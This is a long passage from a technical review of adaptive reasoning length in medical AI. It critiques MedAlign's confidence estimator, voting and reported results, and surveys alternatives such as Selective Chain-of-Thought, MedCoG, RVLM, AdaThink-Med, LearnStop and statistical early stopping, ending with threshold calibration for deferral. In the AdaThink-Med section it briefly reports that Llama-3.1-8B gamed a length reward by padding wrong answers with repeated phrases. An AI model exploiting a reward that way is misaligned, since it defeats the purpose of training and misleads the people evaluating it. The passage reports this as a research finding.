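The method is also undefined for at least one expert. Chen and colleagues delete influences until no loops remain. In any network without loops, at least one expert receives no influence from the others, so the system has no μ to nudge that expert towards, and Chen and colleagues do not explain what it does instead.

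### What the estimator learns to predict

Training penalises the squared difference between the estimator's uncertainty, which is 1 − base, and a target:

loss = (1 − base − target)²

The target is a low number if the expert's top prediction at that step is right and a high number if it is wrong. The paper does not give the two numbers. If they are 0 and 1, the squared-error penalty is lowest on average when the reported probability is the true one. If they are 0.1 and 0.9, the best base score for a prediction that is right 95% of the time would be only 0.86.

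It is also unclear what counts as a prediction. Each step of the printed algorithm produces one token, so the target seems to depend on whether the expert's most likely next token is correct. After the words "the edge of the", an expert can easily predict "lung" and still be wrong about the pneumothorax. An estimator trained on every token would mostly learn where the wording is predictable. Chen and colleagues may have applied the loss only where the expert gives its answer, but the formulas do not include that restriction.

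Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a similar network on a more direct target, whether an intermediate answer was correct. They split chains of thought on maths and logic questions into sections that each contained such an answer, and the network learned to predict its correctness from the hidden state at the end of the section. For an 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark, the network's AUROC was 0.84 and its ECE was 3 percentage points. Results were weaker on unfamiliar questions. A network trained on school maths had an AUROC of 0.56 on logic questions, and its ECE rose to 25 points on competition maths. A hospital should therefore expect to retrain or at least recheck such an estimator for each kind of question.

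### Five chains and a vote

MedAlign runs the chosen expert at five sites, which represent separate institutions. Each site generates its own chain of thought, halts when its confidence reaches the threshold, and sends its chain, answer and score to a central server. Once three of the five sites have halted, the others stop reasoning too.

The server groups the three answers by meaning. If one group contains a supermajority, the server returns the answer with the highest confidence in that group. Otherwise, a language model checks the conflicting chains for errors and writes a final answer. The paper's text describes this reviewer as an independent model, but its algorithm uses the same expert that wrote the chains. The paper does not define a supermajority, so it is unclear whether two matching answers out of three are enough.

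The algorithm gives all five sites the same expert, prompt and retrieved text, so their chains differ mainly because words are sampled randomly. The vote is therefore close to measuring sampling agreement across five runs, and it likewise misses errors that the runs repeat. Chen and colleagues simulated the sites on one machine and did not test network delays or differences between real hospitals' scanners and patients.

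The paper also does not specify what happens if fewer than three sites halt before the maximum length. This would be a natural point to defer, because the expert has reached its reasoning limit without becoming confident enough to halt. But MedAlign cannot defer, and its algorithm groups whatever answers the server has received, even if there are none.

### A threshold that the printed score cannot reach

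Chen and colleagues report a confidence threshold of 0.8. The base score is at most 1 and the penalty can only lower it, so the highest confidence that the printed formula can give is:

σ(1) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73

With this formula, no site would ever halt. The formula also distorts the base score, because a base score of 0, which means the answer is certainly wrong, becomes a confidence of 0.5 when there is no penalty. The software that produced the results must differ from the published equations.

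Two plausible corrections lead to different decisions on the chest film. The software may use the network's raw output, before the sigmoid σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A base score of 0.90 corresponds to a raw output of 2.20, so the confidence would be σ(2.20 − 0.21) = 0.88 and the chain would halt. Alternatively, the software may leave out the final σ, in which case the confidence would be 0.90 − 0.21 = 0.69 and the expert would continue reasoning.

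The paper does not link to code or give values for α, ε and s, so another team could not rebuild the estimator from the description alone. Chen and colleagues posted the preprint on 24 October 2025 and had not revised it by February 2026. It has no known independent replication or published critique.

### What changed when parts were removed

Chen and colleagues tested MedAlign on two collections of chest X-rays, IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR, and one of eye images, Harvard-FairVLMed. They used 80% of each collection for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The table gives accuracy and average time per question for the full system; three versions, each with one part replaced or removed; and the original LLaVA-Med model prompted to reason.

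| Version | IU-Xray | Harvard-FairVLMed | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MedAlign | 96.3%, 2.14 s | 97.7%, 2.62 s | 95.6%, 2.29 s |
| Simpler confidence score | 90.9%, 2.09 s | 91.4%, 2.44 s | 90.7%, 2.25 s |
| Simpler choice of expert | 92.5%, 1.99 s | 94.4%, 2.28 s | 93.2%, 2.16 s |
| No preference training | 88.1%, 4.37 s | 89.4%, 5.08 s | 86.1%, 3.30 s |
| LLaVA-Med with chain of thought | 86.3%, 2.26 s | 83.5%, 4.88 s | 71.9%, 4.66 s |

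The second row is the best evidence for the estimator. Replacing the estimator with a simpler confidence score lowered accuracy by 5.4, 6.3 and 5.0 percentage points, while the time per question changed by less than 0.2 seconds. If the times reflect the length of the reasoning chains, both versions reasoned for about as long on average. In that case, the simpler score must have ended some chains too early and let others run on for no benefit.

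The comparison is hard to interpret further because the paper does not define the simpler score. It mentions maximum log-probability as an example of a conventional measure, but the row's original label, "w/o Meta-cognitive adjustment", could mean that only the stability penalty was missing. The paper also does not state whether the researchers chose a new threshold for the simpler score, and a threshold of 0.8 could be stricter or more lenient on a different scale. It omits the number of test questions and any margin of error, though on 500 questions a five-point gap would be about three standard errors.

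Preference training mattered more than the estimator. Removing the training lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 9.5 points and raised the time per question by 44% to 104%. The training should not affect the time per token, so the reasoning chains probably grew longer because the estimator took longer to reach its threshold. The shorter reasoning therefore seems to depend on both the training and the halting rule.

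The headline 51.6% reduction in length is relative to fixed-depth reasoning, which has no row in the table. Chen and colleagues write that MedAlign matches the accuracy of the fixed-depth version, but they do not report that version's overall accuracy. The reduction also applies to each chain separately, so five chains that are each 48.4% of full length contain 2.4 times as much text as one full-length chain.

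There are several reasons for caution about the test. Prompting LLaVA-Med to reason raised its accuracy in this test by 4 to 29 points, whereas Wu and colleagues found that reasoning lowered the average accuracy of all seven models they tested on medical images. The paper reporting the test does not state whether the researchers kept each patient's images within one part of the split, or removed reports on test patients from the retrieval databases. Either kind of overlap could raise the scores. Its abstract also gives 11.85% as the largest gain in F1 over the retrieval baselines, but the results show it is the smallest of the three gains over the best such baseline.

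### Why the halted chains were more accurate

On MIMIC-CXR, chains that the estimator halted were right 97.5% of the time, compared with 82.0% for chains that continued to the full length. Chen and colleagues treat this gap as evidence that adaptive halting is better than fixed-depth reasoning. But the estimator halts a chain only when it is confident, so clear films tend to end up in the halted group and blurred ones in the full-length group.

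Suppose the model reads 1,000 films and gets 858 of the 880 easy ones and 98 of the 120 hard ones right. An estimator that halts on the easy films and continues on the hard ones would produce the same percentages as the paper, even if halting never changed an answer.

These group sizes are close to what the reported figures imply. If the halted and full-length chains together make up the test set, and h is the share that halted, then:

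0.975 × h + 0.820 × (1 − h) = 0.9564

This gives h = 0.88. This value is approximate because the two accuracies are for chains, while the overall accuracy of 95.64% is for final answers after the vote.

The 82% could instead be the accuracy of a separate run in which every chain went to full length. That would contradict the statement that MedAlign matches fixed-depth accuracy, since 82% is almost 14 points below MedAlign's accuracy. It would also conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that raising the confidence threshold lengthened the chains and improved F1. A higher threshold brings the system closer to fixed-depth reasoning, so the trend suggests that halting early sacrifices some accuracy for speed.

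In studies of text models, question difficulty can distort comparisons of reasoning length. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that longer responses were less often correct, and noted that the extra length might either cause errors or reflect harder questions. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) grouped maths questions by how often a model solved them. Harder questions led to longer chains, but within each group, correct chains were still shorter than incorrect ones. Difficulty therefore explains part of the pattern, but length may also help predict whether an answer is correct among questions of similar difficulty.

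To measure the effect of halting, the researchers would have to let the halted chains continue and compare each chain's answer at the halting point with its final answer. If accuracy stayed at 97.5%, halting would have saved time without reducing accuracy. If it fell to 95%, halting would have prevented later reasoning from replacing some right answers with wrong ones. If it rose to 99%, the estimator would have halted some chains too soon.

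The same gap is more useful as evidence about deferral, which MedAlign does not attempt. If the system had sent every unhalted case to a clinician, it would have deferred about 12% of the films and avoided roughly half of its errors. Its coverage would have been 88% and its selective error 2.5%. Under Chow's rule, answering the halted cases as a group is better than deferring them only if an error is less than 40 times as bad as a review. At the earlier figure of 50, deferring every case would have been better, unless a stricter threshold could pick out a safer group to answer.

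### Recognising a hard question or a failing chain

An estimator can predict errors well by recognising hard questions, without detecting whether a particular chain of thought is going wrong. On a blurred chest film, it might give low scores to all five chains, including those that reach the right answer. Such scores are useful for deciding when to defer to a clinician, but they do not show whether more reasoning would help.

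Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two abilities by dividing AUROC into two parts:

overall AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. A score that depends only on the question is the same for every answer to it, so its AUROC within questions is 0.5. With one chain per question, λ is 0, so the overall AUROC includes no comparisons between chains on the same question.

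Bulut tested how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a model's answer is right. Each of 192,315 answers to maths problems by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was scored by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem were right. This score predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873, without using the chain of thought.

The next test used 128 maths problems, with 256 chains per problem from a smaller model. A simple network given the hidden states of the first four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. On the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers to compare, its AUROC within problems was 0.496, no better than chance. A network trained to compare chains on the same problem did only slightly better, at 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of that signal came from three problems on which the model rarely failed.

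These tests covered only early tokens and maths, so they do not rule out a better signal later in a chain, after the model has stated an intermediate answer. Zhang and colleagues applied their network at such points but did not report results within individual questions. Bulut predicts that Zhang's figures would be lower if measured that way.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that the first 48 tokens of a reasoning chain give some indication of whether that chain is right. On synthetic logic questions, a network that read those tokens scored the right chain above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs, each pair answering the same question. But once the model had finished several chains, adding the network's score to their agreement did not measurably improve decisions about when to abstain. MedAlign already runs five chains, so its estimator should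 have to improve on the agreement among them.

MedAlign reasons until its confidence is high, so it reasons longest on the hardest films. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length affected accuracy mainly on questions a model could solve some of the time. On the hardest questions, accuracy stayed low at every length. If medical images follow the same pattern, most of the extra reasoning on those films does not improve accuracy.

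### What a fair comparison would need

Zhang and colleagues compared learned halting with a fixed rule. Their estimator stopped the reasoning when its score for an intermediate answer passed a threshold, while the fixed rule stopped it after a set number of intermediate answers. At a similar number of tokens, accuracy on MATH was 87.4% with the estimator and about 82.5% with the fixed rule. With a higher threshold, the estimator matched the 88.6% accuracy of full-length reasoning and used 19% fewer tokens. This is better evidence for learned halting than MedAlign provides, but it comes from maths problems and a text model.

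Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, ran a similar comparison with networks that detect when a model has settled on its final answer, right or wrong. Halting at that point was more accurate than cutting the same chains at a fixed percentage of their length. On MATH-500, the strictest version kept 98% of the full-length accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the rate of halting before the model had settled reached 21% for one model, and the researchers warn that even a small share of premature halts may be unacceptable in medicine.

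A learned estimator also needs to beat simpler scores that receive equal tuning. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) compared a trained network with answer-token probability and entropy for deciding, before any reasoning, whether a text model should reason. On 500 maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 92.2% accuracy with the trained network, 93.2% with answer-token probability and 92.6% with entropy, using similar numbers of tokens. This decision differs from MedAlign's, but the result gives no reason to assume that training an estimator is worth the effort.

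A fair test of MedAlign would start by running every chain to full length on the same medical images. At regular points, the researchers would record the estimator's score, the simpler scores and the answer the expert would give if it stopped there. They could then apply each halting rule to these chains and compare accuracy at the same average length. Each threshold would come from a calibration set that shares no patients with the test set.

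The vote needs a separate control. In the maths study, shorter chains were more often right than longer ones within groups of similar difficulty, so taking the first three answers to arrive might improve accuracy without any estimator. To test this, the researchers could let all five chains end naturally, take the first three answers and compare the result with MedAlign's.

They should also report ECE and AUROC for the estimator, both across questions and among chains on the same question. Chen and colleagues report neither, so a MedAlign confidence of 0.8 hasn't been shown to correspond to a probability of 0.8. They did test the system on noisy images and text, and report that it kept more than 85% of its F1 at 40% noise, although their method section describes noise levels only up to 30%. The same noisy images could be used to test whether the estimator's confidence falls as the expert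 makes more mistakes.

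## Other rules for deciding how long to reason

MedAlign decides when to stop by running an estimator during the chain of thought. Other systems set the length of the reasoning before it starts, or train the model to write less on easy questions. Some also stop partway but use simpler signals, such as whether the model keeps giving the same answer. Researchers have tested most of these rules on text, and almost all of the systems answer every case instead of deferring some to a clinician.

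### Asking whether a question needs reasoning

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason or Not to*, propose Selective Chain-of-Thought, a method that needs only a prompt. The prompt tells the model to decide first whether a question needs reasoning, then to write a chain of thought if it does and answer directly if it doesn't. A question about whether a drug treats a given disease may need only recall, while one with a long patient history and misleading details may need several steps of reasoning.

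The researchers compared this method with always reasoning, using two small models and four sets of medical text questions. The method shortened output most for Qwen2.5-7B on questions about research abstracts, where the model wrote 47% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 72.8%. On 244 questions from Spanish health exams, the same model wrote 19% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 71.7%. That gain is only 14 questions, so some of it may be due to chance.

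The abstract gives token savings of 8% to 47%, but the full results are less consistent. Llama-3.1-8B used 1% and 7% more tokens on two of the four question sets and saved only 3% on another. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points in six of the eight combinations of model and question set.

When the researchers told Qwen to reason for a fixed number of words, its accuracy peaked at around 200 to 300 words. Selective Chain-of-Thought scored close to that peak with fewer tokens. The main results do not include a version that answers every question without reasoning, so it is unclear how much these questions needed it. The method also relies on the model to judge whether it needs to reason, and models' stated confidence has often predicted their errors poorly.

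### Choosing between reasoning and outside knowledge

Zhao, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *MedCoG*, let the model choose outside knowledge as well as reasoning. The model rates each question for complexity, familiarity and knowledge density, which is how far the answer depends on specific medical facts. The "Cog" in the name refers to meta-cognition, but these are the model's own ratings, not the output of a trained estimator. The system compares each rating with a threshold set on validation questions:

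- If all three ratings are low, the model answers directly.
- If any rating is high, it writes a chain of thought.
- If familiarity is high, it also receives similar past questions with their reasoning.
- If knowledge density is high, it also receives facts from a medical knowledge graph, which is a network of linked medical facts.

After a look-up, the model judges whether the facts are sufficient. If they are not, it can refine the search for up to two cycles or reason with what it has.

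Under this rule, the model directly answers an unfamiliar question that it rates as simple, but uses a chain of thought and worked examples for a familiar textbook case. The rule is sensible for deciding when past examples will be relevant but poor for deciding when to be cautious, because a model is more likely to misjudge an unfamiliar case.

Before building the system, Zhao and colleagues tested each strategy with GPT-4o on the MedQA exam questions and on a hard subset of them.

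| Strategy | All MedQA questions | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 87.80% | 32% |
| Chain of thought | 89.55% | 41% |
| Chain of thought and past questions | 89.08% | 42% |
| Chain of thought and knowledge graph | 87.43% | 37% |
| Chain of thought and both | 88.85% | 50% |
| At least one of the five is right | 98.98% | 67% |

Adding facts from the knowledge graph to the chain of thought lowered accuracy on both sets, perhaps because many of the facts were irrelevant. Adding both kinds of knowledge helped on the hard questions but not on the full set. More material therefore doesn't always help, which supports choosing it case by case.

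Zhao and colleagues treat the last row as the upper limit for a perfect choice of strategy. This limit is generous because it counts lucky guesses. Five random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 76% of the time, but no rule could reliably pick out the correct guess.

The main result for MedCoG is an "inference density" of 6.2 on five sets of hard questions. To calculate it, the researchers fitted a curve to the accuracy and cost of earlier methods:

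accuracy = α × ln(cost) + β

They then found the cost at which the curve reaches MedCoG's accuracy and divided it by MedCoG's actual cost. On a logarithmic curve, a modest gain in accuracy means a large multiple of cost. For example, if a tenfold increase in cost added 10 points of accuracy, a method 8 points above the curve would have a density of 6.3. MedCoG's density of 6.2 is evidence that it did better than the trend, but the number doesn't come from a comparison with an actual system that costs 6.2 times as much.

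### Setting a budget from the scan

Selective Chain-of-Thought and MedCoG judge the question, while RVLM sets its budget from the image. Mayumu, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *RVLM*, have Gemini 2.5 Flash examine a scan by writing short programs. At each step, the model can crop the image, compare two views or put a narrower question to another copy of itself. For brain tumours, a separate component called RecursionRouter sets the number of steps in advance from an outline of the tumour's parts:

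complexity = 0.35 × H/1.585 + 0.30 × min(V/50, 1) + 0.25 × R/3 + 0.10 × T

H measures how evenly the volume is spread over the parts, up to a maximum of 1.585. V is the total volume in cubic centimetres, R is the number of parts, from one to three, and T is 1 if any part is smaller than half a cubic centimetre. The researchers chose the weights by hand. A score below 0.25 gives three steps, a score of at least 0.25 gives four, at least 0.45 gives five, and at least 0.65 gives six.

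One of the two test patients had a 9.83 cubic centimetre tumour with a single part, so H and T are zero. The complexity is 0.30 × 0.197 + 0.25 × 0.333 = 0.14, which gives three steps. The other patient's tumour was smaller, at 2.58 cubic centimetres, but it had two parts. Its complexity is 0.36, which gives four steps.

The score describes the tumour's structure, not the model's uncertainty, so a small tumour with one part gets the smallest budget even if the scan is blurred and the model cannot identify the tumour. The formula also needs an outline of the tumour, which the dataset supplied in these tests. The chest X-ray in the study had no outline, so the router set no budget for it.

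RecursionRouter also has a rule for stalled reasoning. A step counts as productive if it consults another copy of the model, prints at least 20 characters or stores a new result. The router stops after two unproductive steps in a row, but only once the model has passed its recommended budget. In the printed algorithm, the loop seems to end at that budget. If so, the stall rule could never take effect. The rule also measures activity, so a model that keeps printing the same wrong description would count as productive.

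Mayumu and colleagues report that the budget matched the number of steps used on both tumours. This is weak evidence if the budget also capped the number of steps. The evaluation covers two brain MRI patients and one chest X-ray, and only 10 of 16 repeat runs on the MRI patients finished. On the chest X-ray, the system correctly reported no pneumothorax, but it described widespread lung abnormalities where the radiologist had found clear lungs. It took three steps and had no way to defer.

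### Training a model to write less on easy questions

AdaThink-Med changes the model, so it needs no separate rule when in use. In *Optimizing Inference-Time Compute for Medical Reasoning via Uncertainty Quantification*, Rui, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with a text model already trained by reinforcement learning to answer medical questions, then continue training it with a reward that depends on length.

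The model answers each training question eight times. For each answer, the method calculates the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and averages it over the 20% of tokens where it is highest. It rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 across the batch, which gives an uncertainty u. The difficulty of the question is then:

difficulty = 1 − (1/8) × Σ correct × (0.5 × (1 − u) + 0.5)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer adds nothing to the sum, whatever its confidence, so confident mistakes make a question count as hard.

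Suppose the model answers an easy question correctly all eight times, with u = 0.2. Each answer contributes 0.9, so the difficulty is 1 − 7.2/8 = 0.10. On a hard question, it is right only two times out of eight, with u = 0.6. Each right answer contributes 0.7, so the difficulty is 1 − 1.4/8 = 0.83. The method sets its threshold so that about 70% of the questions in a batch count as easy. Suppose the threshold here is 0.5.

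The length reward depends on the answer's length L, the average length for easy or hard questions, and a factor ρ = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − u):

easy question, right answer: max(0, 1 − ρ × L / average easy length)

hard question, wrong answer: min(1, ρ × L / average hard length − 1)

All other answers get a length reward of zero. If easy answers average 200 tokens, a right 50-token answer to the easy question gets 1 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.78, while a right 200-token one gets 0.10. If hard answers average 400 tokens, a wrong 400-token answer to the hard question gets 0.7 − 1 = −0.30, while a wrong 800-token one gets 0.40. The model therefore learns to be brief on questions it gets right and to explore further on those it gets wrong. The length reward has half the weight of the reward for a right answer, so a long wrong answer should still earn less than a right one.

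As printed, the formula includes a factor ρ that rewards confidence in wrong answers. The wrong answer of 800 tokens would have earned 0.80 instead of 0.40 if it had been more confident, with u = 0.2. On easy questions, ρ also makes a confident right answer earn less than a hesitant one of the same length. Training with this formula could make token entropy a worse guide to errors, so a hospital that wanted to use the trained model's probabilities for deferral would need to check them again.

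### Why plain length penalties collapsed

Rui and colleagues compared their reward with two simpler ones. The Kimi1.5 method rewards shorter answers on every question, and ShortBetter pushes each answer towards the shortest correct one in its group. With both methods, accuracy and answer length dropped sharply partway through training and did not recover.

The researchers first suspected the multiple-choice format, since a model can name a letter without reasoning. They repeated the training without answer options, but both methods collapsed again, and the models stopped giving meaningful answers or following instructions. With a plain length penalty, a model can easily gain reward by cutting words, and it has no incentive to write more once accuracy starts to fall. Rewarding longer wrong answers on hard questions adds that incentive.

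That reward also created a loophole. Llama-3.1-8B learned to fill wrong answers with repeated phrases, and its accuracy fell to 13% until the researchers added a penalty for repetition.

### What shorter answers cost

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same model, AdaThink-Med cut the average answer of Qwen2.5-7B from 497 to 106 tokens on six sets of medical text questions, and average accuracy rose by 0.25 percentage points to 54.99%. In the same comparison for Llama-3.1-8B, average length fell from 410 to 64 tokens and average accuracy fell by 1.13 points to 55.59%.

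The loss on MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions, was larger than the averages indicate. Llama's accuracy there fell from 72.5% to 67.0% as its answers shrank from 438 to 36 tokens. Answer length also did not follow difficulty closely. MedXpertQA was the hardest set by the method's own difficulty score, yet Llama's answers there averaged 35 tokens, the shortest of the six sets.

When the researchers used a stricter setting that counted about 90% of questions as easy, Qwen's answers averaged 10 tokens and its accuracy was still 53.4%, which shows how little these questions depended on written reasoning. The researchers consider this setting a failure, but it scored higher than the one they chose on their own measure of the trade-off between accuracy and length.

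Clinicians also compared the models on written records from 796 cardiac stroke cases. Without knowing which model wrote each text, they rated AdaThink-Med's diagnoses 83.2% accurate, compared with 81.7% for the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the only test on images, the models wrote reports for chest X-rays. A language model judged AdaThink-Med's reports more complete and less repetitive than those from four other length-control methods, but the comparison did not measure whether the findings were correct.

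### Taking trial answers partway

A system can also interrupt the chain of thought, ask for an answer and let the model continue if the answer does not look final. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), Dong, Qin and Shah give an example from Qwen3-32B. Two people's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the model has to find the older one's age in ten years, which is 109. It reasoned for 1,060 tokens. The trial answers were:

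| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The model had the right answer after 512 tokens and spent the rest of the chain confirming it. A rule that stops when two trial answers in a row agree would have stopped at 128 tokens with the wrong answer, 99, which leaves out the ten years that should have been added. Requiring three matching answers would have worked here, but the model would have had to reason to the end.

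Other rules use the probability of the trial answer, its entropy or a sudden jump in its probability. Dong and colleagues combined several signals in a small classifier called LearnStop. It takes trial answers at up to 14 points during reasoning and uses features such as their probability, how often they have repeated, the length of the reasoning so far and the frequency of words like "wait".

LearnStop predicts whether stopping is safe, not whether the trial answer is right. Stopping is safe unless it makes the model miss a question that full reasoning would have answered correctly, so it also counts as safe when the model would be wrong either way. On a blurred chest film, a high score could mean that further reasoning won't help and the model should defer. The score is therefore suitable for deciding when to stop reasoning, but not whether to accept the answer.

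### Limiting what early stopping loses

Dong and colleagues also put a statistical limit on the damage from stopping early. The operator chooses the largest acceptable share of lost questions, such as 5% of all questions. If a stopping rule loses k of n calibration questions, the test asks how likely such a good result would be if the true share were 5%:

p-value = probability of k or fewer losses in n questions at a 5% loss rate

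A rule passes if its p-value is at most 0.05. A rule that has no losses on n calibration questions has a p-value of 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 59, so no early-stopping rule can pass with fewer questions. The procedure tests rules from cautious to aggressive, stops at the first failure and uses the most aggressive rule that passed.

The limit covers only the errors that early stopping adds. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Qwen3-8B was right 75.7% of the time with full reasoning and 73.6% with LearnStop. The stopping rule stayed within its 5% limit, yet 26% of the answers were wrong. A hospital would still need to test selective error separately.

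The limit also applies only to questions like those in the calibration set. When the researchers used a rule on a different benchmark without recalibrating it, the average loss exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 pairs of benchmarks and reached 51% in the worst case. Most failures occurred when a rule calibrated on questions that needed short reasoning was used on questions that needed more. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the average loss below 5% in every pair.

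### Whether learned stopping beats a fixed limit

The MedAlign paper does not compare its method with a fixed limit chosen equally carefully. Dong and colleagues made this kind of comparison for LearnStop on 15 combinations of four text models and five benchmarks, none of them medical. They applied the same 5% limit on losses to LearnStop and to a single token limit for every question. On average, LearnStop saved 22.7% of the tokens and the fixed limit saved 20.5%.

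The averages combine opposite results from different test sets. On maths problems with written answers, LearnStop saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the fixed limit for the two Qwen3 models. On MMLU-Pro, the fixed limit saved 4 to 14 points more than LearnStop for all four models. With Qwen3-32B, for example, the fixed limit saved 33% and LearnStop saved 19%.

Rules based on a single signal did worse. When the procedure could choose among four of them, it saved less than the fixed limit in 13 of the 15 combinations. A signal that sometimes indicates confidence in a wrong answer needs a strict threshold to stay within the 5% limit, and a strict threshold stops few questions early.

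A simple classifier that read Qwen3-8B's hidden state did no better than the fixed limit or LearnStop. On one set of maths problems it saved 14%, about the same as the fixed limit and well below LearnStop's 25%. On MMLU-Pro it saved 19%, less than both. These results come from one classifier on one model, and a better classifier might save more.

Engineers should therefore test a fixed limit first, because it needs no training and only one interruption. LearnStop's advantage also depends on how the hospital pays for the model. Some services charge again for all the earlier text each time the system requests a trial answer, and in the maths tests that charge could erase the advantage. On the researchers' own server, response times fell in line with the number of tokens.

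### An example from general images

*From Perception to Integration* (Xu, Tiwari and Zhang, 2026) tested learned halting on vision-language models, but not on medical images. It first used drawings of coloured shapes to find out when reasoning helps. Without reasoning, four models averaged 87% to 91% accuracy on single judgements, such as the colour of a marked object. They averaged 59% when they had to combine several judgements to find which side had more red circles, where guessing gives 50%. Reasoning raised that average to 76%, though one model got slightly worse. This suggests that reasoning helps more with combining visual facts than with recognising them.

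One halting rule checks the model every 256 tokens. A small classifier uses the model's hidden state, its change since the last check, and the length of the reasoning so far to estimate whether the model could answer correctly now. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system ends the reasoning and prompts the model for an answer.

On MMStar, a benchmark of general image questions, Qwen3.5-4B's average reasoning length fell from 2,041 tokens to 255, with accuracy almost unchanged at 64.9%. Across all four models, average reasoning length fell from 1,650 tokens to 345, and accuracy rose from 61.7% to 64.8%.

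Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy held steady when it stopped early because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. With full reasoning, the model reached its limit of 6,144 tokens before finishing 267 of the 1,500 questions. Stopping early gained 96 right answers on those questions but lost 95 on the questions it had finished with full reasoning. Part of the benefit therefore came from forcing the model to answer when it would otherwise have run out of tokens without answering. In medicine, it might be better to defer to a clinician in those cases than to force an answer.

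The classifier also stopped 94.7% of the questions at the first check, so a fixed limit of 256 tokens would have given nearly the same result for this model. Xu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The researchers used their classifier's score only to decide when to stop reasoning. Because the classifier predicts whether the answer is right, its score could in principle also help decide when to defer to a clinician. The score would need correction first, because the training gives right and wrong answers equal total weight even when right answers are more common.

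### Halting because the model expresses doubt

Most halting rules stop a model once it is confident, which may never happen if the question has no answer. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, instead stop the model when its chain of thought contains unusually many expressions of doubt. They compiled a list of 102 such phrases, including "impossible to determine", by comparing chains written for ordinary maths problems with chains for the same problems after removing necessary information. Counting these phrases requires only the written text, so the method works with hosted models that show their reasoning.

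The first of their two rules compares the number of phrases with the number expected from answerable questions. If the average gap between phrases is μ tokens, with standard deviation σ, and the model has used N phrases in t tokens, then:

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(t × σ²/μ³)

Suppose that μ and σ are both 100. After 1,000 tokens, the expected number of phrases is 10 and the standard deviation is 3.2, so 18 phrases give Z = 2.53. If the system makes up to eight checks and is allowed to wrongly halt 5% of answerable questions, the threshold is about 2.49, so the model stops reasoning. With 17 phrases, Z would be 2.21 and the model would continue. The formula assumes that the gaps are independent, which is only roughly true of text.

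The second rule avoids that assumption. It divides the number of phrases by the length at every check and records the highest value in each calibration chain. With 99 chains and a 5% limit, the threshold is the fifth-highest of these recorded values. The chance of halting on a new answerable question is at most 5% if the question comes from the same population as the calibration questions. Neither rule guarantees how many unanswerable questions it will catch.

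Calibration requires only answerable questions, which is useful because a hospital can't list every way a request might be incomplete. When the reasoning stops, the system can abstain, ask for clarification or summarise what is uncertain. Xie and colleagues tested 12 text models on maths and science questions and found the clearest gains in maths.

A doctor might ask whether a pneumothorax on the chest film has grown since yesterday but supply only today's image. A model that keeps writing that it can't compare the films without the earlier one would trigger the rule, and the system could defer. The rule would miss a model that calls a skin fold "a visible pleural line" and then reasons without expressing doubt. Radiologists also routinely use cautious phrases, so the list would need new phrases and would have to be recalibrated for medical images.

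A deferral system could combine this rule with one that stops when the model reaches a stable, confident answer. It would give that answer, but defer to a clinician if doubt built up or the reasoning budget ran out. Dong and colleagues describe a related method, Conformal Thinking, which sets one threshold for stopping when the model is confident and another for giving up on questions it is unlikely to solve.

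### The rules side by side

With most of these rules, the model uses less computation and always gives an answer. None involves gathering new evidence about the patient, unlike a system that decides when to stop ordering clinical tests. In the table, "can defer" means the published method includes a way to withhold an answer.

| Method | What it reads | Needs training? | Tested on medical images? | Can defer? |
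|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Chain-of-Thought | The question | No | No, medical text | No |
| MedCoG | The question and any facts it looks up | No, but it needs validation questions for its thresholds | No, medical text | No |
| RVLM with RecursionRouter | A tumour outline and the activity at each step | No | Yes, three patients | No |
| AdaThink-Med | The question when in use; right answers and token entropy in training | Yes, the whole model | Only for writing X-ray reports | No |
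| Fixed token limit | The number of tokens | No, but it needs a calibration set | No, general text | No |
| LearnStop | Trial answers, their probabilities and the written reasoning | Yes, a small classifier | No, general text | No |
| Hidden-state detector for vision-language models | The hidden state and the length so far | Yes, a small classifier | No, general images | No |
| Statistical early stopping | Phrases that express doubt | No, but it needs answerable calibration questions | No, maths and science text | Yes, by abstaining |

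## Setting thresholds and checking the error rate they give

Deferral and halting rules both need a threshold, and a hospital needs evidence that the threshold will keep errors low on patients the model has not seen. Chow's formula sets the threshold by weighing the harm of an error against the burden of a review, but it works only if the confidence score is an accurate probability. A hospital can instead decide what error rate it will tolerate among accepted answers and use labelled cases to find a threshold that stays within that limit. This works with any score, because the errors are counted directly and the score does not have to be an accurate probability.

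### The order of the steps

1. Fix the largest acceptable selective error, the smallest useful coverage and the acceptable risk of approving a bad rule.
2. Use one group of patients to choose a few candidate rules.
3. Freeze everything that affects the result, including the model, the prompt, the confidence estimator, the thresholds, the order of the tests and the definition of a right answer.
4. Test the candidates on a calibration set of patients whose labels nobody has used.

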